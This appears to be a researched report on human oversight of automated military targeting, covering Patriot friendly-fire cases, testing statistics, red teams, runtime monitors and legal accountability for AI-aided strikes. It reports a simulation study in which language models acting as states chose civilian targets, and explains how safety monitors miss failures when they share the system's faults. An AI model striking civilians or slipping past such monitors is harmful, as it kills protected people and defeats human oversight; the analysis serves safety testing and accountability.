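The Defense Science Board identified three general failings:

- The encrypted IFF performed very poorly. Exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
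- Air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The board recommended more control for the operators, which would require new software, displays and training.

### How the Army taught crews to trust Patriot

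After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works, and that when it fails they need time to work out what is going on.

Hawley traces the problem to the decision to take Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard. Safeguard was a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where planners would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for the slower mode, and the Army became very confident in the automatic one.

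Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army then reduced Patriot crews' training and experience. Its investigators later criticised the training for "rote drills". Crews could carry out a firing sequence quickly but had little practice in asking whether a track made sense. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had atrophied.

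Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with a person at the controls.

Like Hawley, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board found that crews had learned to trust the system. This part of his account is therefore well supported, although he had warned of such accidents and had an interest in being proved right. The Army later taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they had not trained for, and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

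### Does an approval button prove control?

In September 2026, members of the US Congress discussed these problems at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time, and said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International added that the speed makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

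Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that small changes in the input can greatly change a statistical system's output. This makes a reviewer's experience less useful. A system that has labelled a hundred similar buildings correctly may mislabel the next one because of a shadow.

The hearing opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car when a US squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic in his face and ordered the soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A reviewer viewing a drone image would not have seen the man's expression. But Ellison had to read a stranger's face correctly in a moment, and another soldier might have fired.

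Supporters of decision-support software answer that people make more mistakes without it. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, only 48% of the options people produced on their own were viable. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the commission that AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Even Hawley, who criticizes Patriot, thinks a large missile attack would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

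*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the person and raised it otherwise. Adding a human approver can therefore make a good system worse, and an officer using a good system may not get the full benefit of its accuracy.

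If a person and an AI together do worse on a test than the AI alone, that is not enough to justify removing the person. The AI may do worse once the enemy changes tactics, and the two together may still do better than the person alone. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite a 2024 review that found people did better with AI than alone, but argue that this gain disappears when people accept the output without checking it.

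Supporters and critics of the software may also be counting different things. Suppose that an unaided staff picks 100 targets a day, of which 10 are wrong. With software it picks 1,000, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers catch 30 of those. Supporters can correctly say that the error rate among approved targets has fallen from 10% to about 2%, but critics are also right that the number of wrong targets has doubled from 10 to 20. Deciding whether this is an improvement requires judging whether the extra targets were worth attacking.

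Software also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the people in the larger cell were probably not checking targets, but some of them might have known that a targeted building had become a school.

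### Which safeguards help, and what they cost

Showing the sources behind a recommendation gives the reviewer something to check. The reviewer needs the original records, such as a ship's manifest, not just the system's explanation. If checking takes five minutes per recommendation, 1,000 recommendations take 83 hours, and finishing them in a day would require three to four teams working around the clock. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely.

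Another option is to withhold the software's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an answer. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, which may help explain why they usually kept their answers. But no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments do not show whether the delay helped. This method is also slow, because the reviewer has to do the whole job unaided. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 recommendations would take 250 hours. A headquarters could instead use this method on a random 100 of them, which would take 25 hours and show roughly how often its staff and software disagree.

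Delaying the shot, a separate measure, would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the object had been a real missile flying at 700 m/s, a 20-second wait would have let it come 14 km closer.

Exercises with planted errors take little time during operations because most of the work comes beforehand. The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews with "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system. Neither reports a trial showing that such training reduces real errors. Lyell and Coiera's finding still makes such a reduction plausible, because crews who regularly see the system fail should be less likely to assume it is right.

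Planting errors can also show how often reviewers catch them. Suppose an exercise hides 20 false targets among 1,000 real recommendations. Reviewing the false targets at 14.4 minutes each adds less than five hours of work. If the reviewers catch 12, their estimated catch rate is 60%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If the false targets are planted in a live target list, someone outside the review team has to remove any that the reviewers miss before a strike can go ahead.

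Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose teaching officers to argue against the machine's recommendation, record the reasons for their decisions, and practise working without digital tools. These proposals are reasonable but take time. If recording reasons took three minutes per decision, it would add 50 hours to the work on 1,000 targets.

The strictest safeguard is to require approval from higher up. After the F/A-18 shootdown, Patriot units could no longer fire without specific authorisation from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval. Patriot launched no more missiles during the war, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

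Some safeguards add no delay at the moment of firing. The British inquiry wanted classification criteria that matched the missiles Iraq was thought to have, and the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Either might have protected the Tornado without relying on the Patriot crew to notice the error. But narrow criteria could miss a weapon that intelligence analysts did not know about, and an enemy who discovered a safe corridor could send a missile along it.

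## What testing can and cannot show before use

The Army could have trained Patriot crews to expect misclassified aircraft, but nobody can train crews for errors that testing has missed. Computer scientists were already debating such errors in 1984, the year after DARPA published its plan for military AI.

### The reliability dispute of the 1980s

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which computer researchers had founded out of concern about nuclear war. In an assessment reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1985), they accepted that AI was powerful but denied that it would make weapons reliable in unforeseen situations. DARPA wanted AI because battles had become too fast for people and too unpredictable for ordinary programs. The three replied that people handle surprises with common sense, which is very hard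 to write down as rules because nobody knows in advance which knowledge will matter. Someone giving a friend directions, for example, does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. An expert system had only the rules its programmers had thought of, so it was liable to react strangely to the surprises DARPA wanted it to handle.

They gave the example of US missile-warning computers. False alarms had come from a moonrise, a flock of geese and a failing chip that put stray numbers into a message about how many missiles were approaching. In another case, an operator mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated a simulated attack as real. People had always had time to recognise the mistake. The software presumably processed the data on the training tape correctly, so a test of the software alone would have found no fault.

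The critics thought reliable decisions at such speeds might be impossible "with computers or with humans", so their argument also counted against any defence that depended on split-second decisions.

Others concentrated on the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), President Reagan's separate plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist David Parnas explained why he had resigned in June 1985 from the panel that advised on its battle management software. An engineer who knows that a bridge holds 30 tonnes can be confident that it holds 20, but software test results can't be extended in this way, because one changed digit can send a program down an untested branch. Parnas also argued that nobody could test the system realistically before the war it was meant for. Jonathan Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence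 in weapons* collects his articles from 1985 to 1987, including one in *The Atlantic* that explained the software problem to general readers. Herbert Lin went further in Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), arguing that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible. The United States never built the space-based system, so it is not known whether its software would have been reliable.

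At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Joseph Biden asked DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, about a president who made a mistake during a missile attack. Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." The remark made the critics' case easier, but it is poor evidence of what he expected. Roland and Shiman report that he did not believe missile defence would work and moved as much of the work on it as he could out of DARPA.

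In its Strategic Computing program, DARPA counted on expert systems to explain their recommendations and on people to correct the rules quickly. Suppose a system recommends sending a frigate, and an officer asks why. The system lists the rule it applied, the officer sees that the rule ignores the weather, and a programmer adds an exception that afternoon. But the system can list only rules that someone has written, so if no rule covers sea ice, the explanation will look complete even though it leaves sea ice out.

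### What followed

Expert systems had the weaknesses their critics described. Most of the problems a retired pilot found in the Pilot's Associate were omissions, which a list of the rules it had applied would not have revealed. According to Defense Media Network, exceptions to rules were everywhere, and expert systems handled them badly. Demonstrations hid this problem, as when the Autonomous Land Vehicle performed well on the one road its engineers had prepared for.

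In a panel discussion published by Waldrop, Schank and colleagues (1985), the AI researcher Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among experienced colleagues about inflated expectations, and sketched a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed within five years. Two members of the Defense Science Board's panel dissented from its generally favourable review. One of them, Robert Everett, who had helped develop an earlier US air-defence system, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers.

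DARPA was partly right that problems could be corrected quickly. Gaps in the Pilot's Associate were easy to find once someone looked for them. But repairs could be slower than DARPA had hoped, as they were with the Navy's FRESH, because its developers had trouble telling program faults from bad data.

Language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from text and can easily suggest what to do about a fallen tree, although the critics doubted that anyone could write such knowledge down. Automatic translation, which the critics cited as an unfulfilled promise of AI, is now routine on phones. But learned models have no readable rules, so developers cannot correct them in the way DARPA had counted on and have to rely more heavily on running the system many times and counting the failures.

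### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can ask how high p could be and still produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

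| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten live trials a day, that is more than eight years of testing. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. Even a system that fails once in 30,000 uses, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

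Real tests are much smaller. In the tests announced in August 2026, an AI agent flew 27 intercepts against a crewed jet. Even if all 27 succeeded and were independent, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten. If Patriot batteries had shot down no friendly aircraft in the 41,000 coalition flights of the 2003 Iraq war, that would have shown only that the rate of such shootdowns was below about 1 in 14,000 flights.

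An error rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. A headquarters that acts on 1,000 recommendations a day would make one such error every ten days on average.

The rule assumes that testers cannot see inside the system. Engineers who can read the code may need fewer trials, as with the F-16's collision-avoidance software, whose calculation they can check line by line. They can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. But a proof that software correctly finds objects matching a stored description of a missile launcher would not stop it from mistaking a crane for a launcher if the description fits both.

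### When the trials stop counting

The trials have to be independent. Running the same image through the same software 30,000 times is effectively one trial. Similarly, if a vehicle makes 3,000 runs on 30 courses, and whether it fails depends mostly on the course, the testers have effectively tested 30 cases. The upper bound on failures is then closer to 10% of courses than to 0.1% of runs.

The trials also have to match the conditions of use. A vehicle that never fails on open ground but fails in 5% of woodland runs would have an overall failure rate of 1 in 2,000 if only 1% of its test runs were in woodland. It would then have a 61% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure. If the army sent it to a country where half its runs were through woodland, the failure rate would rise to 2.5%, 50 times the rate in the trials, even though the vehicle had not changed and the testers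 had reported their results honestly.

An enemy makes the mismatch worse by choosing the conditions. A flaw that affects one situation in 10,000 rarely causes a failure when situations come up by chance, but once the enemy finds that situation and can recreate it, the system may fail nearly every time. The aircrews who beat the radar in DARPA's example could repeat their manoeuvre on every raid until the software changed.

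Earlier test results also can no longer be relied on after retraining, because the system itself has changed. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on a large set of images, and retraining removes 60 of them but adds ten new ones. The new model makes half as many mistakes, but crews who had learned where the old one went wrong may now trust it in ten cases where they shouldn't. RACER's developers can retrain their driving software in a day, far less time than 30,000 live runs would take.

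Developers can rerun recorded cases on each new version in a few hours, which is a good way to catch old errors that have come back. But if they adjust the model after every run until it passes, it may learn the quirks of those particular recordings. Recordings also don't change in response to what the software does. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the recording doesn't show what the vehicle would have encountered.

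### Simulation

A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight and can include collisions and missile attacks that would be too dangerous to stage. The results apply to the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it. Suppose a system passes all 30,000 simulated missions, but 2% of real missions involve something the simulator leaves out, such as smoke on a camera lens. If the system fails in half of those missions, its real failure rate is at least 1%, 100 times the 0.01% bound from the simulated trials.

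Engineers can check a simulator by flying or driving some of the same missions for real and comparing the results. This reveals errors in features the simulator already has, such as tyre grip. It is less likely to reveal a missing feature, such as the sensor errors left out of the simulated dogfights of 2020, unless that feature affects one of the real missions.

### Testing language models on the law of war

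Researchers also use simulation to study how language models choose targets. Ordinary benchmarks measure factual recall, reasoning or coding, so a high score does little to predict which buildings a model would attack. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for the countries involved and chose actions over a series of turns. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, and used a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm each model tolerated.

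All three models chose civilian targets, which breaks the rule that armed forces must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation, on average | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Average simulated casualty value | 17.6 | 28.4 |

The average casualty value also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with a single question per model, or one that ended after the first few turns, would not have shown this increase.

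A benchmark of this size can rule out a model that fails this often, but it cannot show that a model is safe. An even split would have given each model 30 simulations. A model that breaks the rule in two-thirds of them is clearly unfit to choose targets, but a model that never breaks it in 30 simulations could still have a true breach rate of nearly 10%.

Drinkall used public models without military adaptation and does not claim to predict how adapted models would behave. The models acted as agents, whereas a decision-support system makes recommendations that officers could reject. All three models are well behind those available in late 2026, so the exact rates are poor evidence about current systems.

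The difference between the models is likely to matter for longer. The Pentagon cleared GPT-4o for classified use in January 2025, and two months later it hired a team of companies to build Thunderforge, a planning system that uses language models to draft operations plans and simulate courses of action. Replacing one model with another in such a system could change how often the system recommends civilian targets, even if the new model scores higher on every ordinary benchmark.

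### Red teams

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail, as an enemy would. Because its members search for weak points deliberately, they can find in a week a flaw that random trials might miss for years.

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA project in which engineers spent six days training a robot's software to detect people, using US Marines who walked around in front of its sensors. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The software had learned what walking people look like, and it missed an approaching box that any human sentry would have noticed.

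The Marines were trying to fool the software, so their 100% success rate does not show how often it would miss an ordinary patrol. A red team's failure is harder to interpret, because the system may be robust or the team may have lacked time or imagination. A real enemy may have months to prepare and a captured robot to practise on. Developers can fix the flaws that a red team finds, but a model retrained to detect cardboard boxes may still miss a person under a blanket.

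### Monitors that hand over control

Engineers can also accept that complex software will sometimes fail and add a simpler program to catch the failure. A runtime monitor checks each command while the system is operating:

1. The complex software proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle will be after carrying it out.
3. It checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the vehicle to safety from there.
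4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over until the danger has passed.

The F-16's collision-avoidance system does much the same with a human pilot in place of the complex software.

Because the backup and the monitor are simple, engineers can check them far more thoroughly than a learned model. The monitor can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the complex software fails in 1% of uses and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, the whole system fails once in 10,000 uses. Testers could support the first figure with about 300 trials without a failure, and the second with about 300 planted failures, all of them caught. The total is about 600 trials, compared with about 30,000 to support the one-in-10,000 figure directly.

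The saving depends on the two programs failing for different reasons. Suppose that a tenth of the software's failures come from a wrong position estimate and the monitor uses the same estimate. The monitor will miss all of those failures, and the system will fail about once in 900 uses. A separate position sensor would help, but it would add weight and produce more conflicting readings.

A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on and a clear test of danger. A supply truck can usually stop, and an aircraft about to hit a hill can climb. Targeting is much harder. A ship that holds fire on an approaching object will spare a returning friendly fighter, but may be destroyed if the object is a missile. Software can calculate height above the ground, but no simple formula distinguishes a school from a barracks. A monitor could block strikes on every building on a no-strike list, but this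 would not protect a school missing from the list.

### Staged release and field monitoring

An armed force can begin with a few systems and minor tasks, and give the software more to do as evidence builds up. In the safest first stage, the software receives live data but nobody acts on its output. The Navy did this in 1986 with its test bed near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters. Staff can then compare the software's answers with their own decisions under real rather than simulated conditions.

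But most of this experience comes from peacetime or quiet sectors. A ship's identification software may sort friendly aircraft correctly for two years without encountering jamming. The first day of a war can bring more unfamiliar situations than the whole trial period, just when commanders most want to expand the software's use. They could limit that expansion by deciding beforehand how many errors they would accept before returning the system to the previous stage.

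Field monitoring means continuing to count errors after release. It can detect drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those in the training data, but detection takes time. Suppose analysts check 100 randomly chosen outputs each week and raise an alarm if they find six or more errors. If the usual error rate is 2%, they will have a false alarm about once a year. If the rate doubles to 4%, they will take nearly five weeks, on average, to raise the alarm. At 1,000 outputs a day, the software would make about 1,300 errors in that time instead of 650. Checking more outputs would shorten the delay but take more of the analysts' time.

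Analysts also have to find out what the right answer was. A driver soon knows that a vehicle has gone into a ditch, but a force that carries out an air strike may never learn that it hit the wrong building unless somebody investigates. Officials reportedly skipped the usual intelligence assessment after the strike on the school in Minab. If staff record a strike as successful because the missile hit its coordinates, the monitoring data will look excellent even if the target list is getting worse.

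### The Pentagon's rules and its testing office

Somebody has to require these checks, pay for them and decide when a changed model needs new ones. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the rules for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The pathway, created in 2020, replaces long lists of fixed requirements with frequent small releases. This suits software that needs quick repairs, but each release can introduce a model that behaves differently.

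Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI project and a hypothetical ordinary software project through the plans and decisions the pathway requires before development starts. At each point they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. The rules consistently covered cybersecurity and building software in separate modules. They gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model was made, deciding when to retrain it, or dealing with drift.

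The Pentagon has guidance on testing AI, including a framework and more detailed advice from 2024. Lugo and Davis found that these supplementary documents filled some gaps, but that the main instructions did not build the AI controls into the plans that program offices must write. Each office therefore has to interpret the guidance for itself. One office's test plan might require retraining and a full set of new tests if accuracy falls by two percentage points, while another office might leave that decision to the contractor, and both could be following the pathway. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway designed for AI.

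The study used two invented projects, so it shows what the rules require but not what offices do. A careful office may test far more than it has to. The Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI.

The Pentagon has reduced its independent check on testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee tests under realistic combat conditions and report on them to lawmakers and the defense secretary. The armed services run most of the tests, and they often want the weapon they are testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to end its contractor support and shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said a review had found redundant work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

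Cutting duplicated paperwork need not make weapons less safe, but learned models need more repeat testing than older equipment because they may change several times a year. With 46 people, the office cannot examine every retrained model, so program offices and contractors will have to decide which changes are too small to need new tests. The lawyers who review new weapons will often depend on the same test results.

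## Who answers when a decision aided by AI causes harm

Even careful testing misses some faults, so sooner or later a system in service will contribute to a fatal mistake. In one invented case, a US frigate is escorting tankers through a strait at night, during fighting with a nearby country. Its identification software, a learned model that combines radar, infrared video and radio signals, labels an approaching vessel "missile boat" with a score of 94%. The vessel is a neutral country's ferry with a broken transponder. The watch officer, who has 40 seconds to decide, sees the label and a recommendation to fire and approves the strike, which kills 60 passengers.

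Investigators then find that the developer trained the model mostly on daylight images. In a test report, engineers had noted that at night the model labelled one ferry in 200 as a missile boat. The procurement office bought the software anyway and never sent the report to the ships. The captain had given the watch officer a standing order to fire on any missile boat that came within 10 km.

People who ask who is responsible for the deaths may have different things in mind.

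| Kind of accountability | Who decides | What someone usually has to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone who judges the conduct | The person contributed to the harm and could have understood the risk | Blame, an apology |
| Criminal liability | A criminal court | A crime, which for most war crimes includes intent | Prison |
| Military discipline | Senior officers or a court-martial | A failure of duty, which can be mere carelessness | Reprimand, loss of command, punishment |
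| State responsibility | Governments or an international court | A breach of international law by the state | Reparation, an admission |
| Compensation | A civil court, or governments by agreement | In court, fault and causation; for a voluntary payment, nothing | Money |

### The operator

A prosecutor who charged the watch officer with attacking civilians would have to prove intent. Under the article *Mental element* in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, people are liable only if they act "with intent and knowledge", unless another provision sets a different standard. The officer meant to sink a missile boat, so the charge would probably fail.

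It would be stronger if the infrared video had shown rows of passengers at the rail and the officer had chosen not to look. Lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness, consciously accepting a serious risk, is enough for this crime. The UN mission that examined the Minab school strike seems to have thought that something short of a deliberate attack on civilians could be enough. The court could have jurisdiction if the ferry's home country had joined it, even though the United States has not.

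Military discipline has a lower threshold. In US military law, dereliction of duty includes neglect, so it would be enough to show that the officer had a duty to check the video and carelessly failed to. The usual obstacle is the officer's training, because if instructors had taught crews to act on the label, the officer would have done the job as taught.

The families could not collect damages from the officer either. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain, George Little, personally liable for seizing a neutral Danish ship, even though he was following orders. But today, when someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, a federal statute generally makes the US government the defendant instead, and the government has its own immunity.

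The officer clearly contributed to the deaths but could not have known about the test report. Failing to glance at the video is a much smaller moral fault than knowingly firing on a ferry.

### The commander

The captain might face prosecution under the doctrine of command responsibility. The Rome Statute's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors* applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes because the commander failed to control them properly. The prosecutor must also show that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* adds that commanders' duties also bind people who command without official rank, including leaders of armed groups.

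In the ferry case, the prosecution would fail at the start, because if the watch officer committed no crime, the captain had none to prevent or punish. The software cannot count as the guilty subordinate, since a program cannot commit a crime.

Suppose instead that the watch officer had twice fired on boats that were obviously carrying civilians, and the captain had never read the reports. The captain's ignorance might not be a defence, since the ICRC notes that a superior who fails to keep informed can also be liable. But it adds that this is not strict liability (liability without fault), and that commanders have to take only the steps within their power. The customary rule covers commanders who "had reason to know", which some lawyers take to mean that a warning must have reached the commander. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is usually thought to require commanders to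 do more to find out.

A known error rate makes it harder to decide what a commander knew. Suppose an admiral has read the test report and orders the whole fleet to rely on the software. If 1,000 ferries pass the fleet at night, the software will mislabel about five of them, and the chance that it mislabels at least one is over 99%. The admiral is almost certain that a mistake will happen but doesn't know which ferry it will involve. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Courts have not settled whether this covers a known error rate. A prosecutor would also have to show that the admiral expected crews to fire on the mislabelled ferries instead of catching the errors. Human lookouts also make mistakes at a fairly predictable rate, and posting them is not considered a war crime.

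Discipline is again more likely. The captain chose the 10 km rule and could have required a radio call or a look at the video first. Investigators similarly faulted the captain of the Gettysburg for not understanding the weaknesses of the ship's equipment and crew. The frigate's captain could reply that nobody had sent the ship the test report. That would be a good answer about the night-time fault but a poor one about the lack of a second check.

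### The developer

The families could sue the company that made the software. They would have to prove that the company's carelessness made the software defective and that the defect led to the shot. US courts have stopped similar claims before trial because the evidence was secret.

In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and relatives sued the makers of the ship's defences. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), a federal appeals court said the relatives had to prove what the weapons were supposed to do, whether the crew tried to use them, and whether they failed because of the makers' negligence. That required design and test data and the ship's rules of engagement, all of which were classified, so the court dismissed the case. In a sworn declaration, the Navy secretary had listed the radars' accuracy, their false-alarm rates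 and the time they took to recognise a threat among the secrets.

Another group of relatives collected 2,500 pages of evidence that they said was already public, including sworn statements from the Stark's former captain and two former employees of General Dynamics, which made the ship's Phalanx gun system. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992), the Fifth Circuit accepted that a jury might find problems or even wrongdoing in how the company had built and tested Phalanx, but it upheld the dismissal. The documents described the gun's general limits but did not show whether it should have destroyed those missiles in that situation. The judges also feared that witnesses would reveal secrets under cross-examination. The ferry families' suit could be dismissed for the same reasons even if a newspaper had printed the test report.

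If the case did reach trial, the company might use the government contractor defence. It comes from the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot who survived a crash into the sea in 1983 but drowned inside the aircraft. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), ruled by five votes to four that a maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if:

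1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government is immune when it uses its discretion to choose a design, and that suits against contractors would undermine that immunity because companies would either refuse to build the design or charge the government more for it.

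The court also gave examples of cases the defence does not cover. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. Similarly, ordering a stock helicopter by its model number does not show that the government chose how its hatch opens.

A learned model is often more like the air conditioner. The Navy may have specified 95% accuracy, but probably nobody specified how the model should treat a dark vessel with no transponder signal. The defence should therefore be weaker for a fault that arose in training than for one in an approved blueprint. It would be weaker still for a language model that the Navy bought off the shelf. *CACI No. 1246*, a standard instruction for California juries, quotes a 1992 ruling that the defence does not apply to goods that commercial users can readily buy in substantially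 similar form. However, a developer that gave the Navy the test report has at least met the third condition.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject of contractors' liability in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A man employed by Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, built a suicide bomb on the base, and the Army blamed Fluor for failing to supervise him. By six votes to three, the court let an injured soldier, Winston Hencely, pursue his claim because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. The dissenting judges warned that such trials would lead juries to second-guess military decisions and would expose sensitive documents. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), notes that Congress could restore wider protection for contractors by law, or narrow it further.

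The closest real precedent to the ferry is less encouraging for the families. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the makers of Aegis over its design. The Ninth Circuit blocked the claim in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in combat. The judges did not ask whether the Navy had specified the features the relatives called defective.

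After *Hencely*, a court could no longer block the ferry claim merely because the deaths happened in combat. But it could still hold that the developer owed the passengers no duty, because they were the target of the shot, whereas Hencely was an American soldier whom a contractor had failed to protect. The families could answer that the Ninth Circuit's airliner ruling relied partly on the plane's departure from an enemy airfield, whereas their ferry was neutral.

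Contractors sometimes lose in court. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, a proposal for AI companies' internal rules, cites a case in which a jury returned a $42 million verdict against a US defence contractor and an appeals court upheld it in 2026. The proposal adds that no court has yet held an AI provider liable on a comparable legal theory.

### The procurement office

The officials who bought the software had the test report and did nothing about it, so they may deserve more moral blame than the officer who fired. Drinkall argues that choosing between language models for military use means deciding how much legal and moral risk to accept. Accepting a classifier that is weak at night involves the same decision.

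Holding these officials to account would still be difficult. They did not intend the deaths, so a criminal charge is unlikely. To discipline one of them, a superior would have to identify a duty that the official neglected, but the Pentagon's software-buying rules leave much of the testing and monitoring of AI to each office's judgement. One official may have accepted the test results, another written the user manual, and a third cut the night trials to save money. All three may have changed jobs by the time of the shot. The families could not sue over the purchase either, because the government keeps its immunity for such discretionary choices.

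Under the Pentagon's AI principles, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. But The Government Contractor's *Flag On The Field* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 strategy defines "responsible AI" differently, as models without ideological tuning and without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. That definition does not help identify who should have sent the test report to the ships. The strategy also calls for contracts to allow "any lawful use". If a developer could not forbid the Navy to use its model at night, it would have a stronger argument that the Navy was responsible for that decision.

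### The state

Under the international law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The ferry's home country would have to show that the conduct was attributable to the United States and breached an international obligation, but it would not have to name a guilty person.

This makes it possible to combine the failings of several people. The officer who fired did not know about the fault, but the procurement office did. Because both belong to the same state, that state fired despite having been warned. This does not automatically make the shot a breach. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so an honest and reasonable mistake may not violate it. The United States would argue that 40 seconds left no time for more checks. The ferry's country would reply that it had been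 feasible to send the ships a report months earlier.

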